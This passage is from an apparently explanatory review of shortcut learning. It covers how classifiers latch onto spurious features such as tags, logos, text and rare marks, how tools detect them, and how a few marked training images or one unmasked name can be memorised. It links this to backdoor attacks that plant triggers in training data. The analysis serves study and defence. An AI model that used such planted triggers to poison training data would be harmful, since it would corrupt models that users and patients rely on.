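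Heatmaps also gave false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks, so a bright patch over the tag was no evidence that the network used it. The edited horse and car pictures in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues are therefore important, because they show that the tag changed the classifier's answer.

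A user who has never seen the tag may have only untagged images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heatmaps of shortcut and normal networks on such images, and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the user to the shortcut. Their results only partly support this. Three of the four heatmap methods had similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers class as weak, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But a user with only the shortcut network has no normal one to compare it with, and may not recognise the difference as a fault.

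The study with 200 participants is more direct evidence. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. All of them saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend using the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

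| Explanation shown | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and left the normal network's at 4. They gave users some reason to doubt the shortcut network, but a doubtful user might still approve it.

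However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the spurious feature is unknown. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective in that case. An explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that a person looking at it does not notice.

The horse tag is an easier case to detect than the one Adebayo and colleagues simulated. It is visible, stays in roughly the same place, and appears on a fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who looks at ten random horse pictures has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one with the tag. If only one picture in a thousand had it, the chance would be 1 per cent.

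### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The spurious features described so far predicted a label, but models pretrained without category labels can favour irrelevant features too. Many classifiers now start from such a model. One of these pretrained models is CLIP, which learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions.

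In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP. Most of the negative X-rays came from the NIH collection, and the positives came from a GitHub collection that also included some negatives. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 88.6 per cent. It correctly classified all 45 NIH images in the test set but labelled 40 per cent of the 25 GitHub negatives as positive.

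To find out why, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP. PubMedCLIP turns each image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and two images count as similar if the product of their embeddings is large. BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays shown, the similarity came from text written on both images. BiLRP did not need diagnoses or records of where the images came from.

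The false alarms alone do not prove that text caused them, because anything else common to the GitHub images could have done so. An experiment with trucks isolates the effect of text better. BiLRP showed that CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a logo in the corner. The researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added the logo to every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained on images without accompanying text, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

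SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In fish photographs, they responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. When all the test images included people and the categories were rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent for Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels lost only two percentage points.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these preferences mainly to the training tasks. Text in a picture often helps match the picture to its caption, so CLIP learns to detect text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise crops of the same photograph, which they can do using only a person in the centre. More data would not necessarily help, because these features would still be useful for those tasks.

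A developer who builds a classifier on such a model often trains only a new last layer, which can use only the features the model supplies. If the model represents people strongly and fish weakly, even a mild correlation between people and one kind of fish can lead the classifier to identify that fish by the people in the image. Every classifier built on the model has the same weakness, whatever its task. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where many of the researchers work, calls such models a "single point of failure." PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

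Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos rose to 85.0 per cent, and accuracy on the original images was 85.2 per cent. Repairing CLIP itself could benefit every classifier later built on it, so developers would not have to correct a new classifier for each task. It would presumably harm classifiers that need to read text.

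The study also found a spurious feature that ordinary heatmaps could not show clearly. A simple program for factory inspection flagged products whose photographs differed from those of sound products. Its heatmaps highlighted the defects but also scattered patches of background. The researchers divided the relevance between coarse and fine detail and traced the background patches mostly to very fine detail. They then removed this detail by using a smoother method of shrinking the photographs. Image quality improved, but the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the input fixed most of the problem. An analyst can therefore find a feature that is unclear in a pixel heatmap, but only after thinking to look at the image in another way.

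### Automated detection

Newer tools automate more of the search. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde et al. (2025) report finding both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in four medical datasets and reducing their effects. Several tools from 2026 extend the search to text, sound and the embeddings of medical images.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns from training examples without their labels, writing each pattern as a short piece of code that checks whether a text has it. The tool then tests whether each pattern predicts a label, and repeats the test on held-out data. Next, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, much as RoentMod edits X-rays. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

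On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one may imply or contradict the other, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a related model, used only six. The confirmed patterns included negation and word overlap, which researchers had already identified. On a set of online comments, retraining the last layer with groups defined by these patterns gave 70.1 per cent worst-group accuracy, the same as with hand-labelled groups. Rediscovering known shortcuts is a useful check, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would find a new one, because the language models involved may have been trained on text describing the known ones.

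*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that needs only a classifier's outputs and some recordings. The program silences parts of a recording to find which parts affect the prediction, and six audio models describe those parts in words. A language model then looks for concepts that recur across 30 recordings of each category, and the program keeps the concepts that at least three of the six audio models support.

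The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which each target sound occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so the researchers concluded that they had learned to rely on it. The program clearly identified three of these shortcuts. For the fourth, birds with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to use clock sounds to recognise dogs, and the program correctly did not report that shortcut. Five classifiers are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

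*SHORTKIT-ML* needs embeddings, diagnoses and a label for the suspected attribute, so it cannot find a feature that nobody has named. It runs several detectors and counts how many agree. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three of the twelve detectors always raised a false alarm. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated false alarms but missed weak shortcuts, which only five detectors flagged.

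Its results on chest X-rays are harder to interpret. In CheXpert, six to eight of thirteen detectors flagged the patient's sex, or three to five of the ten that remain when the unreliable detectors are excluded. This suggests that the embeddings contain information about sex, but a classifier built on them might not use it for diagnosis.

### Why the feature has to recur

All these tools rely on patterns across many examples, which makes a rare feature hard to find. SpRAy links each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours. A group can separate completely only if all of its members' neighbours are also in the group, so it needs at least $k + 1$ members. With 300 pictures and a natural logarithm, $k$ is about 6, so the smallest group that can separate has seven pictures. A single tagged picture would always have links to untagged ones.

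UNMASK requires a minimum number of examples for each pattern, and its statistical test would rule out a unique feature even without that minimum. In the invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays from earlier, half come from patients with the disease. A name that appears on one X-ray has a 50 per cent chance of being on a diseased patient's image by luck. A pen mark on three X-rays has about a 12 per cent chance of falling only on diseased patients' images. Neither result would be statistically significant, whether or not a network relied on the feature.

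The audio program discards a concept that appears in only one description. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares groups of embeddings, and one embedding is not enough to estimate how a group differs from the rest. A researcher who already suspects a name on one scan can still make a heatmap of that scan, but could not use any of these tools to find which scan to examine.

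## A pattern on a handful of training images

A network can learn a spurious feature from fewer images than tools such as SpRAy need to detect it. Yang and colleagues measured how many training images must contain a spurious pattern before a network associates it with a label.

The researchers used three sets of small images, each with ten categories: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The first two have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For each experiment, they chose a target category, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to some of its training images. They marked between zero and 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a lower maximum in CIFAR-10.

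Three of the seven patterns were small squares, and three were random noise over the whole image, at increasing brightness. The last looked like a handwritten 1, which the researchers added to images of the digit 0. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a small ResNet on CIFAR-10.

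### The spurious score

To see whether a network had learned the pattern, the researchers added it to test images and looked for a rise in the probability of the target category. Let $f_t(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to target category $t$ for test image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the fraction of the $m$ test images for which that probability rises by more than 0.1:

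$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{x : f_t(x') - f_t(x) > 0.1\}$$

Suppose a network gives a picture of a seven a 0.02 probability of being a zero, which rises to 0.15 when the square is added. That picture counts towards the score even though the network still classifies it as a seven. Most pictures of zeros start with a probability close to 1, which cannot rise by 0.1, so with ten categories of equal size the score can't go much above 90 per cent.

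Three images marked with the brightest noise pattern were enough to raise the score significantly above its level with no marked images, for both target categories in all three datasets. Three images are 0.005 per cent of MNIST and 0.006 per cent of CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also report that even one marked image can have a significant effect. They could detect it because the score reflects changes too small to alter the network's answer.

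The procedure resembles a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants marked images in the training data so that the mark later triggers a chosen label. Yang and colleagues note that studies of these attacks often mark 0.1 per cent of the training set, or 50 images in CIFAR-10, and so cannot show how few marked images are enough to produce the effect.

### What makes a pattern easy to learn

Noise patterns generally produced higher scores than squares. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks may learn a pattern more easily when it is spread over many pixels, but most of the noise patterns were also larger. The table gives each pattern's size, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, averaged over the test images.

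| Pattern | Size on MNIST | Size on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest square | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Middle square | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Largest square | 5.00 | 4.34 |
| Faint noise | 3.88 | 7.72 |
| Medium noise | 7.70 | 14.54 |
| Bright noise | 15.19 | 23.20 |
| Shape of a one | 5.98 | 8.00 |

The correlation between a pattern's size and its average score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, every noise pattern is larger than every square, so the effects of spread and size are confounded. Bright noise also partly hides the object in the marked training images, so the network has less of the core feature to learn from.

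Two other results show that the pattern's form mattered little. Networks learned to associate the shape of a one with the label "zero", even though that shape was the core feature of another category. On CIFAR-10, networks learned the pattern even though training randomly shifted and mirrored the images, which kept changing the pattern's position.

The type of network mattered, mainly for small patterns. With fewer than 100 marked images, only the MLPs learned the largest square. A convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters, needed somewhat more marked images, and the networks for CIFAR-10 did not learn it. The number of weights did not reliably predict how much a network was affected. VGG16, with 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than a ResNet with 270,000.

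A test by Yang and colleagues does not support their suggestion that networks whose answers depend on few pixels are more susceptible to small patterns. When they deleted random pixels from images, the MLPs lost the least confidence, even though they were the networks most susceptible to small patterns. Deleting random pixels may be the wrong test, since a network can tolerate scattered gaps and still respond strongly to a bright square in an otherwise empty corner.

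### Clean and marked accuracy

An ordinary test would not have revealed any of this, because clean accuracy did not depend much on the number of marked images. Across all the main experiments, it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 per cent on MNIST and between 87.6 and 89.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. It varied more on Fashion-MNIST, from 85.9 to 90.3 per cent.

For the marked test, Yang and colleagues added the pattern only to images from outside the target category, where associating it with the target could cause errors. Even a network trained on no marked images was less accurate on this test than on clean images, especially with bright noise, so that part of the loss does not come from a learned association.

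Accuracy fell further once about 10 to 100 training images carried the pattern. Ten images are 0.017 per cent of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and 100 images are 0.2 per cent of CIFAR-10. The paper gives the range as 0.001 to 0.01 per cent, which does not match its own counts. The spurious score rose sooner, at three images, because a probability can rise well before the predicted class changes. In some cases marked accuracy held up even with many marked images, but an attacker could still tell more easily that those images had been in the training set.

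### Ten photographs in an unusual setting

Squares and noise are artificial and repeat almost exactly from one picture to the next. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and setting, such as grass or dim light. They made one setting a spurious feature of one category in a few training images, and counted how many test images from other categories the network assigned to that category.

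Yang and colleagues ran nine trials, each with a different combination of setting and category, and repeated each one five times. Ten photographs, by their estimate less than 0.02 per cent of the training set, had a statistically significant effect in five of the nine trials. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in nine trials on average. Bicycles on grass needed 20 photographs, and 100 were enough in all six trials that used grass or dim light.

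No two dim photographs share the same pixels, so the network must have learned something more general than an exact pattern. A setting also changes much of the picture, so it counts as large in the table above. The test doesn't show how many photographs of a smaller object, such as a pen mark, it would take to have the same effect.

### The change at zero coverage

To explain why so few images matter, Yang and colleagues analysed linear regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. The correct score is +1 for the target category and −1 for the other. Each example has a core feature of squared size $A$. A fraction $c$ of all examples, all from the target category, also have a pattern of squared size $S$. Both the core feature and the pattern have random noise.

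Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which adding the pattern raises the score. The paper's printed solution contains a slip (the pattern's size stands in one place where the core feature's belongs), but solving its equations again for small coverage gives

$$\Delta \approx \frac{u}{u+A} \times \frac{cS}{v+cS}$$

Here $u$ is the variance of the noise in the core feature plus the strength of weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, and $v$ is the same sum for the pattern.

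The first fraction, $u/(u+A)$, is the gap that the core feature leaves. Without the pattern, a target example scores $A/(u+A)$ on average instead of the correct value of 1. The pattern can fill this gap, so it has more influence when the core feature is weak or noisy. The second fraction is the share of the gap that the pattern fills. It rises from 0 towards 1 as coverage grows, and reaches one half when $c = v/S$.

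The next table gives the second fraction for a training set of 60,000 images and three values of $S/v$, the strength of the pattern relative to noise and weight decay.

| Marked images | Coverage | $S/v = 10$ | $S/v = 500$ | $S/v = 20{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 2.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.017% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 1.6% | 45% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 14% | 89% | 99.7% |

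Yang and colleagues call this rise a phase transition at zero coverage, and describe the effect as spontaneous rather than gradual. The formula supports this description only if $v = 0$, which requires a pattern without noise and training without weight decay. In that case, the effect jumps as soon as coverage exceeds zero. Otherwise it rises continuously with coverage, though very steeply for a strong pattern. When coverage is close enough to zero, halving the number of marked images halves the effect, as one would expect if a rare spurious feature were simply a small shortcut.

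Yang and colleagues' model treats the squares as noiseless patterns, so without weight decay the faintest square should have its full effect at once. But in the experiments, networks learned the bright noise much more easily than the smallest square. Limited training time may explain the discrepancy, because in linear models stopping early acts much like weight decay. The analysis also assumes unlimited data from a fixed distribution, so it can't describe a model that fits one particular image. The researchers do not claim that it extends to neural networks.

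### Weight decay, input noise and deletion

The formula suggests two remedies, stronger weight decay and random noise added to the training images. Both increase $v$, so the pattern needs higher coverage to have the same effect. But both also increase $u$, which weakens the core feature and widens the gap for the pattern to fill. In the linear model, added noise reduced the effect of the pattern but also lowered clean and marked accuracy. Weight decay could improve accuracy under some conditions, such as when the pattern was strong but had low coverage and the core feature had little noise.

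At a suitable strength, both remedies lowered the spurious score in real networks and raised marked accuracy, with little loss of clean accuracy. Neither fully prevented the networks from learning the pattern. A third method, which limits the size of each weight update, lowered the score only when it also lowered accuracy.

Linear theory may not reliably predict the right amount of weight decay. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports that a two-layer network with many more weights than it needed still relied heavily on spurious features when trained with almost no weight decay, in sharp contrast to the paper's result for linear regression.

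Deleting the marked images after training did not work either. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the bright noise from 3 to 100 images and tried two standard ways to remove those images' influence. The first was to continue training for 70 more passes without them. The second, group influence, estimates how the weights would have differed without the images and adjusts the weights to match. Spurious scores stayed about the same after both.

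Continued training without the marked images may fail to remove the association because none of the remaining images contains the pattern, so nothing in the data contradicts it. The network also classifies these images well already, so further training on them changes it little. Retraining from scratch without the marked images would remove the association but can take a lot of compute. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, would provably limit how much any small group of examples can change the result, but the noise may greatly reduce accuracy.

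### Easy images and hard images

Yang and colleagues marked images at random. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that the effect depends strongly on which images carry the feature.

The first experiment used a classifier that separates men from women in CelebA photographs. In training, 10 per cent of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The classifier was far less accurate on women with glasses than a network trained only on faces without glasses. If the training set had equal numbers of men and women, 5 per cent of its images would show glasses, making them much less common than the usual backgrounds in Waterbirds but not rare.

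The lower coverage makes the feature harder to find. Just Train Twice depends on the errors of a briefly trained network, and here those errors did not show which men wore glasses, even when half the men did.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 and a much rarer feature. The researchers trained a network on the ordinary images for ten passes and gave each image a difficulty score, $\lVert p - y \rVert_2$, where $p$ is the network's list of ten probabilities and $y$ is the correct list, with 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest. An image scores 0.14 if the network assigns 0.9 to the right category and 0.1 to one other, and 1.13 if it assigns 0.2 to the right category and 0.8 to one other.

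They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images from one category and trained a new network. One version used the category's easiest images and the other used its hardest. The 100 images made up 2 per cent of the category and 0.2 per cent of the training set. To test the network, they drew the same line on every test image of a second category and counted how many the network assigned to the first category.

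The network misclassified almost all of these test images when the line was on the hardest training images. With the line on the easiest ones, the network misclassified almost none by the end of training, even when the line was wider. The many errors it made early on disappeared in the second half of training. Between these extremes, errors increased faster than difficulty did.

Gradient starvation helps explain the difference, because each image's effect on the weights is multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct label. If 100 marked images have $p = 0.99$ from their core features, these factors add up to 1, but if $p = 0.2$, they add up to 80, and the line is an easy way to reduce the loss. The linear model behaves the same way, since it uses the pattern to fit whatever the core feature leaves unfitted.

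Some of the hardest images may be mislabelled and so have no core feature for their label. *Data Pruning* (2026) reports that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing images in order of this difficulty score worked about as well as removing the mislabelled ones first. A network can fit a mislabelled image only by using something other than the object, and it could use a line. Mulchandani and Kim did not separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled but difficult ones.

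Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with text, using MultiNLI sentence pairs. They removed every pair that contained a negation, then added the word "never" to 100 pairs labelled "contradiction", out of 191,504 training pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4 per cent without the added word. It fell to 55.2 per cent when the word was added to the easiest pairs, and to 1.0 per cent when it was added to the hardest. The 12-point drop suggests that easy examples contribute to the shortcut, though far less than hard ones, whereas Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute.

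### Pruning the hardest images

If a few hard images teach the network most of the shortcut, removing them should weaken it. In the CelebA experiment, removing the hardest 10 per cent of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97 per cent of them brought no improvement. (The main text puts glasses on 10 per cent of the men, but an appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses out of 5,000, so these results may come from the more heavily skewed version.)

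Developers usually do not know which images have the spurious feature. Mulchandani and Kim found that images of men with glasses were spread evenly across the range of difficulty, so the pair removed the hardest images in each category, with or without glasses. This also reduced reliance on glasses. When they applied the same method to photographs of dog sleds and skis, which share snowy backgrounds, the network labelled fewer dog sleds as skis.

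The same rule would backfire on Waterbirds, where the background makes most images easy if it matches the bird. The hardest images are mainly the mismatched ones, and the network needs those to learn that the background is unreliable. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove the hardest images only from the matched groups. They did the same for negation words in the standard version of MultiNLI.

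| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Pruning | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Pruning did better than group DRO on Waterbirds and worse on the other dataset, but its lead on Waterbirds is doubtful because Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent with group DRO. Pruning is simpler because it changes only the data, but on these two datasets it needs the same group labels as group DRO.

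NC State (2025), where both researchers work, said the method had no significant adverse effects. That fits the CelebA results, where overall accuracy hardly changed, but on Waterbirds average accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Hard images also have value, as Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment showed. In a medical dataset, the hardest positive cases could include unusual forms of the disease, which a diagnostic network should learn to recognise.

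A developer also has to know which rule applies, which depends on how strong the unknown feature is. The wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) dropped the hardest 20 per cent of the Waterbirds images without using group labels, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81.2 to 28.6 per cent. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), which covers ten datasets, also reports that the result depends strongly on the difficulty score, the selection rule and the number of images kept.

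### Separating two kinds of difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi's method, which does not need group labels, avoids the choice by giving each image two difficulty scores, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature.

1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass, give more weight to the images with the lowest loss, so that the network learns mainly the easy spurious feature.
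2. Train a second network with the logarithms of the first network's probabilities added to its scores. The second network gains little by repeating what the first one already predicts, so it has to learn the core feature.
3. Record each image's average loss over training in each network. This average is a cheap substitute for the memorisation value.
4. Keep images with a high loss in the first network, since these probably lack the spurious feature. Fill the remaining places from the other images according to their loss in the second network.
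5. Train an ordinary network on the images kept.

When the method keeps less than 40 per cent of the data, step 4 normally selects images from across the whole range of core difficulty. When the method keeps more, step 4 selects the images with the easiest core features, much as Mulchandani and Kim do. The next table compares ordinary training on all the images, weighted to balance the categories, with training on the selected 10 per cent. Average accuracy is in brackets.

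| Dataset | Spurious feature | All images | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 81.2% (98.0%) | 91.9% (92.8%) |
| Coloured MNIST | Colour of the digit | 56.6% (76.0%) | 83.4% (91.8%) |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Indoors or outdoors | 73.2% (87.3%) | 79.4% (85.0%) |
| UrbanCars-B | City or country background | 66.0% (83.3%) | 84.3% (86.9%) |

On Waterbirds, much of the gain probably comes from balancing matched and mismatched images. The method keeps ten per cent of the training set, about 480 images, and the full set contains 240 images in which the background does not match the bird. If the method keeps all 240, they make up half of the images kept, and the background is no longer a useful cue. A simpler procedure, which used group labels to keep the mismatched images and chose the rest at random, scored 92.7 per cent. On coloured MNIST that procedure scored only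 71.7 per cent, so the core-difficulty score seems to matter more there.

Using the smaller dataset takes about 2.1 times as much computation as an ordinary training run the first time. The two scoring networks together take about 1.1 runs, and the final network takes the rest because it goes through its images ten times as often. Developers could then reuse the selected images to train other networks.

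Fazla and Hashemi tested only features that match the label in most of the training images. Their first step relies on such features, because a briefly trained network learns cues that lower the loss on many images. It would be unlikely to learn a pattern on ten images, so its losses would not distinguish those images from the rest. Mulchandani and Kim's rule seems better suited to rare features, since it removes hard images whether or not anyone can identify the mark. However, they did not test pruning on the 100 images with a line.

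Shrinking a dataset without regard to the pattern would not help, because the fraction of images with the pattern would stay about the same. If a developer kept a random tenth of a dataset with 60,000 images, ten of them marked, about one marked image would remain among the 6,000.

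## One name on one chest X-ray

Yang and colleagues varied how many training images carried a pattern, and the lowest nonzero count was one. Hartley and colleagues studied only that case. They use the term "unique feature memorisation" for a network learning a feature that appears once in the training set.

Their main example is a failure of anonymisation. A hospital removes patients' names from its X-rays before sharing them, but misses the name JOHN on one scan. A network trained on the collection may learn to associate the name with that patient's label. Suppose the label was consolidation, which means that fluid or other material has replaced the air in part of a lung. If a later patient's scan also shows the name, the network could report consolidation even if the lungs are healthy. The name could also leak information about the first patient, a risk that research on privacy attacks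 examines.

This can happen only if the later scan shows the name. That is plausible, because hospitals anonymise scans to share them but may leave the names on scans they use for their own patients.

### The M score

To find out whether a network has learned the name, Hartley and colleagues add it to other images and see how the output changes. Let $t$ be the label of the marked training image, $f_t(x)$ the probability that the network gives to $t$ for image $x$, and $x'$ the same image with the name added. The M score is the average change over the $m$ training images that have label $t$:

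$$M = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\,:\,y(x)=t}\left[f_t(x') - f_t(x)\right]$$

If the name raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.34 on one scan and from 0.50 to 0.52 on another, the score for the two scans is the average increase, 0.03. The score can range from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues instead used the spurious score, which counts the images on which the probability rises by more than 0.1.

An outside auditor may not have the training images or know the marked patient's diagnosis, so the score has three versions. For all three, the auditor needs the network's outputs and must know exactly what the feature looks like.

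| Version | What else the tester has | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| White box | The training images and the marked image's label | Average change in that label's probability |
| Grey box | The training images | The same for every label in turn, keeping the highest result |
| Black box | Nothing | The same as grey box, but on images from an unrelated dataset |

In tests on ten networks per dataset, the black-box score tracked the white-box score on CelebA but was less accurate on CIFAR-10. A positive black-box score also doesn't prove that a network memorised the name. A network's probabilities sum to 1, so any changes the name causes add up to zero, and the largest average change over one set of images cannot be negative. A network that had never seen the name would therefore also get a positive score if the name affected its output at all, so an auditor would need to know how high such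 a network scores.

### Results on five datasets

Hartley and colleagues put a 5-by-5-pixel letter A near the top left corner of one image in each of three ordinary image datasets. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, they wrote JOHN in the upper left corner of one scan and drew a black rectangle of the same size on all the others, much as anonymisation software might. They then trained networks with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images. They counted a network as having memorised the feature if adding it raised the probability of the label significantly at the 5 per cent level.

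| Dataset | Unique feature | Network | Runs | Share that memorised it | Average M score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial points) | Value of an extra coordinate | Small MLP | 1,000 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Letter A | Small convolutional network | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Letter A | ResNet-18 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | Letter A | ResNet-18 | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert | JOHN | DenseNet-121 | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

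The CelebA networks had to judge whether a face was attractive. The researchers chose this vague task because many other CelebA tasks were very easy and networks found simple shortcuts in them.

The two largest scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. A network that solves two moons well already gives points with the marked label a probability close to 1 for that label, so the probability can barely rise. An average over both labels could reach about 0.5, because the probability of the marked label can rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 for points with the other label. Hartley and colleagues may have averaged over all the points, and perhaps over all the images in Fashion-MNIST, although the formula includes only one label.

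### Less than one percentage point

On CheXpert, the name raised the probability of the label by an average of 0.7 percentage points. If every scan changed by that amount, a 30 per cent probability of consolidation would rise to 30.7 per cent, and the diagnosis would change only for patients within 0.7 points below the cut-off.

An average can also hide a few large changes. If the model's output rose by 70 points for one scan in 100 and did not change for the rest, the M score would again be 0.007, but the affected patients could receive a wrong diagnosis. The spurious score would be 1 per cent in this case, compared with 0 per cent if every output changed by the same small amount. Hartley and colleagues do not report how the changes varied between scans or how many diagnoses changed.

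A statistically significant effect can still be tiny, because a large enough test can detect very small effects. Suppose the test compares each marked scan with an unmarked copy, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. An average difference of 0.7 points would then be significant with about 140 scans.

The paper also describes no real misdiagnosis. The researchers planted the name themselves, and the later patient called John is hypothetical.

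### Networks that never saw the name

The M score compares marked scans only with unmarked ones, and almost anything new in the corner might shift a prediction slightly. Even a real change in the output therefore does not show that the network has memorized the name. The experiment also needs control networks trained without the name, like those Yang and colleagues trained without marked images.

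Even if a network was never trained on the name, adding it to a scan would probably raise or lower the predicted probability of consolidation a little. With enough scans, almost any consistent change is statistically significant. If rises and falls were equally likely, nearly half of such networks would count as having memorised the name. In a group of ten, six or more would count as having done so 38 per cent of the time.

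Hartley and colleagues do not report any control networks, so the 60 per cent has no baseline. The rate among controls could be higher or lower than half. Ten controls would have been informative. Six affected networks out of ten would be significantly more than in the control group, on a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level, only if at most one control was affected.

Controls do appear in an earlier preprint by two of the same researchers. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, trained 15 MLPs on ordinary MNIST digits and 15 on digits of which one had the letter A in its corner. Their score was also stricter than the later one, because it compared the letter with random patches of the same size:

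$$M_{\text{KL}} = \overline{D}(\text{clean},\ \text{letter}) - \overline{D}(\text{clean},\ \text{random patch})$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the network's whole list of probabilities changes. A positive score means the letter changes the output more than random patches do. Eight of the 15 networks trained with the letter scored above zero, compared with none of the 15 control networks. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 900 trials.

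This is much better evidence than the CheXpert result. Together with Yang and colleagues' result for a single marked image, which also had controls, it makes a good case that small networks can learn a feature from one simple picture.

The preprint's random patches were noise rather than other letters, though, so its scores show that these networks responded unusually strongly to the A, but not whether they would respond the same way to a B. It is also hard to tell from the scores how much the A changes a network's answers. The average score was 0.0013 among the MNIST networks that scored above zero, and 0.38 for a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, though the researchers tested that network with only four marked images.

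### Two moons

Two moons is a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. A network has to predict which crescent a point belongs to from its horizontal and vertical position. Hartley and colleagues added a third coordinate, $z$, which was 0 for every training point except one, where it was 1. $z$ is unrelated to the crescent, just as a name is unrelated to a disease.

Of 500 networks, 82.6 per cent memorised the unique value. On the plane where $z = 1$, their boundary between the crescents had moved, so they misclassified points that they would have classified correctly at $z = 0$. The researchers then added random noise to the third coordinate of the training points, so that values other than 0 were no longer unusual. Only 41.4 per cent of another 500 networks memorised the value. (The paper does not explain why its table of results gives 65 per cent for two moons.)

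Hartley and colleagues conclude that networks are more likely to memorise a feature when it belongs to a rare concept. If JOHN appears on only one scan, it is a unique feature whatever the other scans show. But if every other scan shows some other name, names are a common concept, and the network has many examples that teach it to ignore them. If the same holds for X-rays, anonymisation that misses a single scan could make a network more likely to memorise the remaining name than if no names had been removed. The researchers did not test this on X-rays.

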